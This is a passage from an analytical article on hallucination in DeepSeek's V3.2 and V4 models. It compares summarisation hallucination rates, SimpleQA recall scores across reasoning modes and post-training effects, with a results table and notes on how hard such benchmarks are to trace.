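V3.2's good result is also hard to interpret, because the model can answer with or without a chain of thought and Vectara does not say which mode it used. Vectara lists R1, but not V3.2, among the "thinking models" with rates above 10%, which suggests that V3.2 may have summarised without reasoning. If so, its low rate wouldn't show that DeepSeek had corrected hallucination in its reasoning models.

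Testing V3.2 in its thinking and non-thinking modes would show whether reasoning raises the hallucination rate. This would be a better experiment than comparing R1 with V3, because both modes use the same weights. If the rate were higher in thinking mode, the cause would have to be the reasoning itself or how the model had learned to use it.

Only one published reward in V3.2's training bears on factual accuracy. For search tasks, DeepSeek used a generative reward model to score responses against detailed criteria, and says this allowed it to optimise for both factual reliability and practical helpfulness. R1's helpfulness scorer had no stated criterion for whether a response kept to its source. DeepSeek does not report what the new criteria were or how much they reduced hallucination, and search is a different task from summarising a given text.

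DeepSeek's own evaluation of V4 suggests that the model still tends to add helpful material. In a blind test, annotators compared V4-Pro with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 Chinese office tasks. DeepSeek lists as strengths that V4-Pro anticipates what users want and often provides "supplementary insights", but says it is less good at condensing long texts into short summaries. Extra insights are welcome in a marketing proposal, and V4-Pro could look them up on the web in these tasks. In a summary, adding them would be what Vectara calls overhelping, but DeepSeek did not measure whether V4-Pro does this.

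### Answers from memory

DeepSeek lists SimpleQA scores of 93.4% for V3.1 and 96.8% for Terminus under tool use, where the model can search for the answer. R1-0528 had scored 27.8%, and one user on Hugging Face asked whether V3.1's result was a typo. The increase can easily mislead, because the newer scores measure how well the models find facts. They reveal little about what the models remember or whether they would invent an answer without a search.

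DeepSeek's results for V4 are more useful, but they are not directly comparable with R1's scores either, because they come from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 questions drawn from SimpleQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Base model | No reasoning | High reasoning | Maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 30.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 34.1 |
| V4-Pro | 55.2 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |

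More reasoning goes with better recall in both models. For V4-Pro, the difference between no reasoning and high reasoning could be due to chance, but the 12.9-point gain from no reasoning to maximum reasoning could not. This fits the earlier finding that R1 answered more short factual questions correctly than V3. Comparing modes isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing R1 with V3, because the finished model is the same in each mode, although DeepSeek also allowed longer responses in the higher modes.

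Post-training seems to have reduced both models' recall when they don't reason. Without reasoning, V4-Pro scored 10 points below its base model and V4-Flash scored 7 points below. R1's SimpleQA score had likewise fallen after each round of SFT. Part of the drop in the V4 models may come from a difference in test conditions, since DeepSeek showed the base models 25 worked examples before each question. The finished models may also decline to answer more often.

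That last possibility matters most for hallucination. At maximum reasoning, V4-Pro failed to answer 42.1% of the questions correctly. As with R1's scores, DeepSeek does not say how many of these were false answers and how many were refusals.

The results for Google's models are a further reason to treat factual recall and accurate summarisation as separate abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest SimpleQA-Verified score in DeepSeek's comparison, at 75.6%. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had a hallucination rate of 13.6% on Vectara's newer summarisation test, about four times that of the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

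All these V4 scores are for the preview, and DeepSeek later changed the post-training of V4-Flash for its final release. Even basic scores for such updates can be hard for outsiders to find. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about new models, could trace the benchmarks for one August release only to DeepSeek's WeChat group. Someone had copied them from there to Reddit, where moderators deleted the post, and then to a table on the forum Hacker News.
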